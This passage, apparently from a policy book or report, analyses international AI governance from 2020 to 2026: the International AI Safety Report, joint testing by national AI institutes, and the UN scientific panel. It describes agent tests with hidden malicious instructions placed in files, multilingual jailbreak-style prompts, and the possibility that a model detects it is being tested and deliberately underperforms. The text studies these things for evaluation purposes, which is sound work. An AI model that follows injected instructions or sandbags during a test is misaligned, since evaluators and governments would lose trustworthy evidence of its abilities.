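Western governments had already tried working without China. The Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020 as a French and Canadian initiative, had 29 members by 2023. A US official, Lynn Parker, had said it should be "a good counter to China". Backovsky and Bryson write in *Going Nuclear?* that the partnership hardly knew how to use its experts. The Trump administration had insisted that its terms exclude work on high-level norms and national defence, and its steering committee took the exclusion to mean that experts could not study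 AI governance at all. At the first two annual meetings, the experts sat in the audience, cut off from the governments they were supposed to advise.

Bryson was one of those experts, so this is a frustrated insider's account, but it still shows that like-minded members do not make up for a poor mandate. Backovsky and Bryson thought China's competence in AI entitled it to be treated as a potential partner.

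### How the report works

The summit also produced a review body, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Britain commissioned him to lead an international report on the safety of advanced AI, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

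Each of the 30 countries Britain had invited to Bletchley could nominate one person to the review's Expert Advisory Panel. So could the UN and, later, the EU and the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The panel has stayed at about 30, whereas INFCE grew from 40 countries to 66. Russia, Pakistan and Iran have never had a seat on the AI panel.

Many of the nominees are not independent scientists. The UK government's July 2025 list of the *International AI Safety Report* panel includes Professor Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for China, a Sony executive for Japan and a Commerce Department lawyer for the United States. The nominees comment on drafts but do not write the report.

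Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments do not approve his wording line by line, which is a large departure from IPCC practice, although the British government said it had drawn on that practice.

When panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first look for wording that everyone can accept. If they fail, the Chair decides, and members who still object can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The INFCE reports, by contrast, recorded no dissent. The writers must also explain where experts outside the panel disagree and why.

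The report must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. This lets governments with very different laws take part, much as INFCE's promise to respect each country's choices did. The rule is hard to follow. The 2026 edition devotes a chapter to managing risks and finds that combining several safeguards is more robust than relying on one, which a minister could easily take as advice.

Britain still does much of the work on the report. Its AI Security Institute and Bengio's institute in Montreal provide the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they found a suitable international home for the report.

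### Who backed each edition

Thirty countries, the EU and the UN supported the 2024 interim report. According to Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations supported the 2025 edition. These were the same 30 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN.

The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists nominees from the same three organisations and from 29 countries:

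| Region | Countries with a nominee in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, Mexico |
| Asia and Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |

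Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. American officials did not explain why, but their reason was probably broader than an objection to particular passages, since they could presumably have asked for a footnote. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had warned that partnering with "authoritarian" regimes "never pays off in the long term", a remark that Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* took as aimed at China.

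China, whose conduct had worried opponents of its invitation to Bletchley, stayed on the panel for all three editions, but the United States did not. The practical loss was small because American researchers still wrote much of the 2026 report and the leading American companies still reviewed it. The political loss was larger because an American official who dislikes a finding can now say that Washington never accepted the report.

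Governments also commit to very little by backing an edition. Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Afterwards, a panel member only has to share and promote the findings in their own country.

### What the editions found on biological and cyber misuse

The 2025 edition covered a wide range of harms, including bias, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition covered only "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable models, and left broader questions to others, including the UN's scientific panel. Pouget and colleagues had expected a narrow scope to leave some states dissatisfied. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw asked for fair access to compute and data.

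The 2025 edition reported that an AI system had sometimes written better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access did. One company had raised its own rating of the risk from low to medium. The report added that a real attempt would still take considerable resources and skill.

A year later, Bengio and colleagues had stronger evidence of models' knowledge. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of specialists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice build a weapon. This uncertainty reflects the limits of the tests as much as the models' abilities, and does not by itself prove that the models are dangerous.

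The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people attempting a task with an AI model to people using only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and their participants may not have been typical. A more recent study, which Anthropic conducted on its own model, found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon. Bengio and colleagues therefore conclude that the evidence of real-world uplift is mixed, and that nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing laboratory work still holds people back.

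The cyber findings changed more between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2025 edition reported that AI systems could manage tasks of low and medium complexity, and that state-sponsored groups were exploring their use. The 2026 edition reported strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in actual operations. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people involved only in the main decisions.

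AI systems did well in some competitions but poorly in others. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Another finished in the top 3 per cent of a contest for high-school students but solved none of the problems in a professional one. The writers could not say whether AI had increased the overall number or severity of attacks, since a rise in recorded attacks may also reflect better detection. They also could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

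All of this rests on evidence published before December 2025. By then, nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help, but such a finding can go out of date between editions. The team had already issued two short updates in the year after the 2025 report.

### The network of institutes

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing evidence. Governments turned to their AI safety institutes, several of them set up after the Bletchley summit, to produce new evidence. In November 2024 these institutes and similar offices launched an international network in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

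China and India were both on the report's panel, but neither was a founding member of the network. In February 2025, Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which did not join the network. So governments were less willing to test models with China than to join it on the report's panel.

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and in December 2025 became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name describes its work more precisely and omits the word "safety", which had become unwelcome in Washington.

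### The pilot and the language test

American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first joint test, a pilot, in November 2024. They used one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which each institute could run itself. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when it was supposed to answer from a text. These subjects are not dangerous, so they suited a first attempt at comparing methods.

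Running the same test in two laboratories is not easy. Suppose both give a model the same 100 problems, and it has a 20 per cent chance of solving each one on any attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a score of about 20. A laboratory that allows five attempts and counts any success will report about 67, because the chance of failing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Both have measured the model correctly, but a government that saw only the two scores might think that one laboratory was wrong or had tested a better model.

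Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which the network presented at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the exercise measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so a model might refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Telugu.

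The full account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to get round the models' safeguards. A language model judged the answers, and people checked its judgements. Both the safeguards and the judging model were more reliable in some languages than in others. This matters for countries that depend on other people's tests. The Kenyan government, for example, can learn rather little about a model's safeguards in Kiswahili from a good result in English.

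### The agent test of July 2025

In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe two strands in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the one on cyberattacks. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The full reports on the language test and the agent test do not list the United States as a participant.

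The fraud and leakage strand had 158 tasks, half on each risk. Most came from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Some had been written for chatbots, so the testers turned questions about how to do something into instructions to do it. They also wrote imitation tools so an agent could appear to send money or post a message without affecting anyone.

The tasks presented three kinds of situation, and each had its own definition of a pass:

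| Situation | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | The agent refuses | It does all or part of it |
| The user asks for something harmless, but a file contains a hidden malicious instruction | The agent ignores or refuses the hidden instruction | It follows the instruction in whole or part, or refuses the harmless task |
| The user asks for something harmless, but the request is vague or carries a hidden risk | The agent does it safely or asks for clarification | It refuses, cannot do the task, or may cause harm by misunderstanding it |

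An agent that refused everything would therefore fail many of the tasks. This design is sensible because governments would learn little from testing a model that is safe only when it does nothing useful.

The testers ran the tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu on two agents, a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one. If every task ran in every language on both agents, there were 2,844 attempts to assess. Two other models, also a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, judged the attempts. The smaller judge's developer claims support only for English. Seah and colleagues do not name any of the four models.

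People then labelled each attempt, and the testers calculated how often a judge's pass-or-fail verdict differed from the human label. This measure probably overstates the judges' accuracy somewhat. If a person labelled an attempt as part of a fraud and the judge labelled it as a complete fraud, both counted as a fail and the testers recorded no disagreement. The people could also see the judges' verdicts as they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree.

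The strand also gave little opportunity to compare laboratories, because Singapore ran the main tests for everyone. France and South Korea ran variations of their own, and the participants checked the results in their own languages. A difference between the Hindi and Korean results could therefore reflect the agent, the translation or how strict the labellers were. Singapore gave everyone a common guide to reduce differences in strictness, but it could not eliminate them.

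Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the tests in the cyber strand themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report includes separate analyses of variations in the prompts and of bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers that the agents worked on. Either could change a model's score, though neither is a property of the model. Seah and colleagues say that they were interested mainly in such problems of method, and only secondarily in the models' results. The exercise resembles the seismologists' global tests of 1984 to 2000, which also checked the measuring system first, although those tests had Soviet participants.

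### Evidence that governments cannot share

The rules of Bengio's report call for an open process, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". For biological and cyber misuse, that exception covers much of the best evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that information on states' use of AI is often classified. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold their findings. Researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons may break national security laws, or even the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Publishing their results could also help an attacker.

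Researchers often use harmless substitutes to avoid dangerous experiments. They might test whether a model helps someone grow safe bacteria or make an ordinary drug, and assume that the result is evidence of how much it would help with a pathogen or a nerve agent. The assumption is plausible, but checking it would require the experiments they are trying to avoid.

An open panel makes the problem worse because its drafts go in full to the nominees of 29 governments, including China's. The writers therefore cannot use evidence that a government or company would withhold from any of them. The more clearly a piece of evidence shows how to cause harm, the less likely it is to appear in the report. Industry reviewers do not make up for this evenly, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition but no Chinese developer did.

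One answer is tiered access, in which a few vetted people see the sensitive evidence and everyone else sees less. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which the company had let them access before release. This arrangement can produce very good evidence, but it works best between allies. If Bengio's report had a secret annex that only some panel members could read, the others would have reason to suspect that the public text left out whatever did not suit those members. Secrecy caused the same difficulty in INFCE.

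Summary reporting avoids a formal division. The people who hold the evidence publish a conclusion and keep the details private, as companies do when they announce that they cannot rule out a danger. This takes little effort and reveals little, but outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Even the July 2025 exercise, which used mostly public test sets, left its models unnamed, so outsiders cannot repeat it exactly. A summary can also be too vague to settle anything, as VEREX's was.

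Governments can also share test methods without sharing results. Each government runs the same test on its own models and decides how much to reveal. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, two software packages for testing models, already make this possible. But the methods can themselves be sensitive. To find the worst a model can do, testers need techniques for drawing out its full ability, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models.

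Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, set out four ways in which working with a rival could go wrong. The work could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a weakness in shared software. They applied this list to four areas of research:

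| Area | Example | Main risk with a rival | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much compute a training run used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Common standards for reporting AI incidents | States may push standards that favour their own firms | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A partner may misuse or tamper with them | More difficult |
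| Evaluations | Joint tests of models | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities may leak | More difficult |

Bucknall and colleagues count reviews like Bengio's as protocol work because such reviews codify what is already known. Their ranking fits what governments have done so far, since China takes part in the report but not in the joint tests. However, the ranking rests on the researchers' own judgement of the risks, and they did not try to measure the benefits. Bengio is also one of the many co-authors, so the favourable ranking of reviews is unsurprising.

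Differences within each area may matter more than differences between areas. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in jointly testing whether a model produces false or biased statements, and much more in testing its ability to attack computer networks. By that standard, China could have joined the network's February 2025 language test at very little risk, which would have given the test more Mandarin speakers, but joining the cyber strand that July would have been much riskier.

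The Singapore Consensus of May 2025, a research agenda by scientists from several countries including China and the United States, also looked for topics on which competitors could gain from working together. It compared them to aircraft makers, which compete for sales but share information about safety. The comparison is helpful for accidents, which every manufacturer wants to reduce, but less so for cyberattacks, because a government may want to be able to launch them itself.

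Shared methods would be more useful if a government could check that its rival had run the test honestly and on the model it claimed. Bucknall and colleagues discuss audits whose results outsiders could verify, and early experiments with testing environments that keep the questions private. They consider verification one of the most promising subjects for rivals to study together. But techniques for checking compute are at an early stage, and formal proofs of what a model will do are far from ready for large language models, so for now a government has to decide whether to believe a rival's test results.

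## The United Nations scientific panel on AI, 2024 to 2026

About 140 members of the United Nations took no part, directly or through the EU, in the International AI Safety Report or the joint tests. In 2024 a group of advisers to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a scientific panel that would serve all 193 members. The group's final report also discussed an international AI agency, but governments chose to start with something more modest.

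In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared aims for digital technology. In it, governments agreed to create the panel and start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but left the details for later. Diplomats negotiated in New York for several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote.

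### The panel's terms

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity rather than as representatives of their governments or employers. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 names, weighing candidates' expertise, discipline, region and gender, and their countries' level of technological development. The UN General Assembly then appoints them. Under the Assembly's terms, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

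Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if appointed. The Assembly did not say who should judge these interests or what should happen if a conflict arises.

Each year the panel writes a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research, without doing any testing of its own. It can also write shorter briefs on particular themes. It could report, for instance, that a model's safeguard fails in half of all tests, but it should not tell governments to ban the model.

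In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the arguments over the panel's independence. The developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say in choosing its experts. Richer countries firmly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing it, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

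Governments also wanted to limit UN agencies, which compete for money and mandates, to administrative support. They were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office. In the end that office shares the work with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, but its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates it.

Oweke calls the resolution vague, because governments could not agree on detailed working rules and did not say how the panel should adopt them. They also provided no new money, relying on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027, when the panel may have published only two annual reports.

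### The exclusion of military uses

Negotiators tightened the limit on military subjects over successive drafts. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), they applied the phrase "the non-military domain" only to the Compact's commitments. In the third, they added that the resolution did "not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. In the fourth, of July 2025, they extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly kept that wording and did not define "military purposes".

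The exclusion depends on who uses a model and why, which is a problem for a dual-use technology. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. The panel can study that ability and how a criminal gang might exploit it, but not how an army might use it to attack an enemy's power stations. A nuclear study with a similar limit could discuss terrorists stealing plutonium. It could not discuss a government using its own reprocessing plant to make bombs, although INFCE was set up largely because of that danger.

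The limit probably made the panel easier for military powers to accept, since it would not examine their weapons programmes. But the panel can do little for a government worried mainly about a rival's army. Its members also have to guess where the boundary lies. At their first meeting, Guterres told them that their mandate was "intentionally broad" and that AI would shape peace and security, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

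### Choosing the members

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The 40 people Guterres recommended come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight come from African countries. Russia, Iran and Pakistan each have one national on the UN panel but none on the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs that report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, lead the UN panel.

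The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

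The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" important new technologies. The Inquirer also quotes her as calling the selection "nontransparent" and saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

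Her complaint about authority is weak, because the panel cannot regulate anything and is not supposed to recommend regulation. Her complaint about selection is stronger. UN bodies narrowed down the candidates, the Secretary-General picked the 40, and the Assembly voted on the whole list at once. But six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution that set up this procedure pass without a vote. It was willing to stand alone at that meeting, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that it cast the only vote against another text.

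Mexico's delegate came closest to answering the complaint, praising the "reflection and diligence" of the selection and the balance of the list. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc and China, regretted the vote and said that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. Britain's delegate made the most practical suggestion, asking the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

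Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it had "serious reservations" about the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a managing role at a state-owned bank. The panel's terms require members to disclose such links but do not exclude people who have them. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not withhold its support from the Russian expert without also withholding it from the other 39 people on the list.

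### Dual-use risks in the first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and published its roughly 60-page *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and say that none of them has to endorse every point.

Their most detailed evidence on dual use concerns software flaws. In April 2026 AI developers and large technology and financial companies began using new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws before attackers could find them. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed data packets. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty code 5 million times without detecting it. A model also used flaws that were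 already public in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to write reliable attacks that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

The panel also cites CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software. The best models of 2026 completed 83.1 per cent of its 1,507 tasks, compared with 66.6 per cent for the previous generation and 22.6 per cent a year earlier. However, reproducing a known flaw is easier than breaking into a well-defended network. Developers had restricted access to the newest models, so most independent researchers could not repeat the work.

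Another of the panel's examples suggests that it worked in a hurry. The panel wrote that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose by 1,000 per cent, from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Those figures give a rise of at least 1,300 per cent. The mistake does not weaken the argument, but a longer review would probably have caught it.

The panel gives biology much less attention. One sentence in its security findings says that advanced models could help private actors create biological or other threats. A health ministry would learn far more about biological threats from the International AI Safety Report.

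The panel also rates a developer's ability to limit misuse of a model as greatest, though still insufficient, when the model stays on the developer's own machines, and as close to zero when the weights are open. But open weights also let a country keep sensitive data at home, and nobody can cut off its access later.

### Independent evaluation and unequal access

The panel found that AI developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Developers also set the thresholds at which they consider a model too dangerous to release, and nobody outside the companies verifies these thresholds. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard.

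Outside testers would still face technical problems. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. It may also detect that it is being tested and perform worse than it could, which would make a dangerous ability look harmless. Researchers can train a second program to read a model's internal activity and estimate whether it is being honest, but this requires much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. Testers also need to study the model together with its tools and users, because an agent that can run programs may do things that a chatbot test would not reveal.

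The panel calls the result an "evidence dilemma": governments that act now must rely on weak evidence, but those that wait for better evidence may act too late. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The dilemma is real, but it does not settle whether governments should risk acting too early or too late. A government worried about losing the benefits of AI could also use it to argue for waiting.

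The panel argues that being able to use a model is different from being able to influence it. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

Language makes the gap more dangerous because safeguards, which the institutes' joint language test found to be uneven, are weakest in languages with little digital text. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A safety test written in English would miss this error and might miss a scam built around East African mobile payments. The panel suggests regional safety institutes and secondments for regulators,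 so that more countries can run their own tests.

The panel also warns that a country dependent on foreign computing power is exposed to pressure from anyone who can withdraw it, much as buyers of reactor fuel were in the 1970s. It thinks wider access would reduce this pressure and open new markets for suppliers.

The members sometimes went beyond their non-prescriptive mandate. They write that companies need "legal incentives" to build safer systems and that AI agents require "action". They also call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, developers and scientists. They may well be right, but the panel is a UN body and so has some interest in the answer.

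In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the report's definition of AI, as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, leaves out the people who build them. He thinks this is a political choice presented in neutral language, and that it could carry over into national laws. His criticism of the definition is fair, but it is less fair to the rest of the report, where the panel attributes 91 per cent of notable models in 2025 to private firms and says that those firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

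### The Geneva dialogue and its aftermath

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions in advance. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

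When panel members presented their findings, Song Haitao, one of the two Chinese members, covered governance, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026). He said that developing countries lacked the capacity to assess models, audit their safety and set standards, and that China was helping them through the UN. His first point is in the panel's report. The second sounded more like his government's position, and members who serve in a personal capacity still have national ties.

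Governments took up the findings on access more than those on dual use or evaluation. EJIL: Talk! compared their statements and found that universal access to AI, together with the capacity to govern it, was the one recurring theme that might lead to commitments. Governments were divided on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights law, while the joint statement of the developing countries' bloc and China did not mention human rights. Many delegates called for coordination but said very little about where governments might deal with threats to peace and security.

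This outcome is not surprising. A promise of wider access appeals to most UN members and commits them to little. Evaluating the leading models independently would require cooperation from the few countries where the developers are based, and the most important of these had voted against the panel.

The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, had only to write a summary. The co-chairs of the second must go further by consulting governments and agreeing "common understandings" on priorities before the Assembly reviews the Compact. VEREX had a firmer next step, because a majority of members could call a conference.

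After the Dialogue, the UN launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the commission's more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but nobody from universities or civil society. Its task is to widen access and build trust, not to regulate. Sonia Livingstone, who sits on the scientific panel, was among those who criticized the commission's membership. Because the two bodies have such different relations to industry, the panel may find it harder to show that it is independent.

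The panel planned to publish more thematic briefs and to present its next annual report at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In October 2026, EJIL: Talk! still described the Dialogue mainly as a place to compare national approaches and, where possible, make them compatible.

### The panel and INFCE compared

| | INFCE, 1977 to 1980 | UN panel, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Experts sent by governments | 40 experts in their personal capacity |
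| Duration | 28 months, then dissolved | Standing body, subject to review |
| Membership | 40 countries at first, 66 by the end | The Assembly of 193 states appoints nationals of 37 countries |
| Evidence | Largely national data and delegates' papers | Existing research |
| Military use | Central to the study | Excluded |
| Disagreement | No dissenting views in the reports | Broad consensus, and members need not endorse every point |
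| Effect on governments | No commitment | No commitment |

INFCE used government experts, so for two years officials who would later make nuclear policy had to listen to each other's arguments and agree on wording. The UN panel lacks this process. Its members can write more freely, but no government has to defend or even read the result. The United States provided INFCE's chairman and was closely involved in its work, but it rejects the UN panel, even though two Americans take part. This arrangement protects the panel's science from Washington's vote but does little to change minds in the US government.

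The panel is permanent, which gives it a clear advantage over INFCE and the experts of 1958. If its estimates of AI's cyber abilities are out of date by next year, the same members can revise them.

The choice between national data and published research is less clear-cut. By using research, the panel avoids the optimistic national plans that inflated INFCE's forecasts, but the research has its own biases. The members point out that studies of AI's effects come mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. Industry funds much of the field, which Oweke thinks steers it towards commercial uses and away from social effects. Ministries also don't have to supply figures that researchers have not published.

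Both bodies included participants from states that distrust one another. India, Pakistan and Israel took part in INFCE, and the UN panel has members from those three countries and from Iran, Russia and China, which was not in INFCE. Governments that took part in INFCE had agreed to a discussion with their rivals, but an Iranian and an Israeli scientist who work on the same UN report have not committed their governments to one.

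### Speed, access and overlap

Critics often call the UN too slow for AI, which is a fairer criticism of its political process than of the panel's scientific work. The first report came almost two years after the Compact, and the Assembly's review will not start until late 2027. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, conceded in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". The panel's members, however, produced their report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), while the IPCC takes years over an assessment. Working faster does not make governments decide any sooner, and it can leave less time for review. Oweke notes that long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, and that the panel's thematic briefs will get less scrutiny than its annual reports.

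The panel's lack of access to company systems is a more serious weakness. Its members can say that developers control the evidence, but they cannot inspect an unreleased model or demand test results. Members who work for AI companies may know more than they are free to publish. The panel's terms let it consult outside experts informally, which might help it interpret what is already public.

Giving the panel access would be difficult because its members include nationals of rival powers, as do the nominees who read drafts of the International AI Safety Report. Realistically, the national institutes could do the testing and the panel could compare their published results, but the panel would then depend on what the institutes chose to disclose.

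One criticism of the panel is that it overlaps with the International AI Safety Report. Bengio leads both, and both review existing research without making recommendations. About 100 experts worked on the earlier report, according to the UK government, so the same small field now has to supply writers and reviewers for both. Agreement between the two would also be weaker confirmation than it looks, since they share a chair and much of their evidence.

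The panel answers that other assessments cover fewer regions or sectors, or lack continuity. It covers farming, schools and children's rights as well as security, and its members come from countries that the other report leaves out. Together, the two roughly match the pairing that Pouget and colleagues had proposed. So far, the UN panel has done more to widen participation than to add evidence on dual-use risks.

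## Access to chips and models in return for safeguards, 2022 to 2026

Governments at the Geneva dialogue of July 2026 agreed most readily on wider access to AI, but the UN has no chips or models of its own to provide. A handful of companies make and own them, and a few governments, chiefly the US government, decide where those companies may sell. The US has put conditions on these sales since 2022 and has changed the conditions often, so buyers of AI are in much the same position as buyers of reactor fuel in the 1970s.

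### What buyers depend on

A country that wants to use AI can buy chips and build a data centre, rent computing power from a cloud company, pay a developer for remote use of a model, or download an open-weight model and run it on whatever hardware it has. In every case it also needs engineers who can adapt the system for local use.

The UN's scientific panel cites an estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for everyone else (UN News, 2026). The estimate covers only supercomputers known to researchers, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide theirs, so China's share may be higher. Model development is nearly as concentrated. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13 (Onmanorama, 2026).

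Chip production depends on even fewer suppliers. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, wrote that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and that only the Dutch firm ASML could build the printing machines needed to make them. Rented computing power is also concentrated. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cited a count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues of cloud "regions", the clusters of data centres that rent computing power to the public. Only 30 countries had regions with the graphics processors AI needs. The United States and China had 49 of these regions between them, and the other 28 countries shared 52.

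How quickly a cutoff affects the buyer depends on what is being supplied. A reactor can run for nearly two years after uranium deliveries stop. Installed chips also keep working, though they age and the buyer may be unable to replace them. A customer who uses a model remotely can lose access on the day the supplier withdraws it.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched the models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that the government withdrew the restrictions about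 three weeks later.

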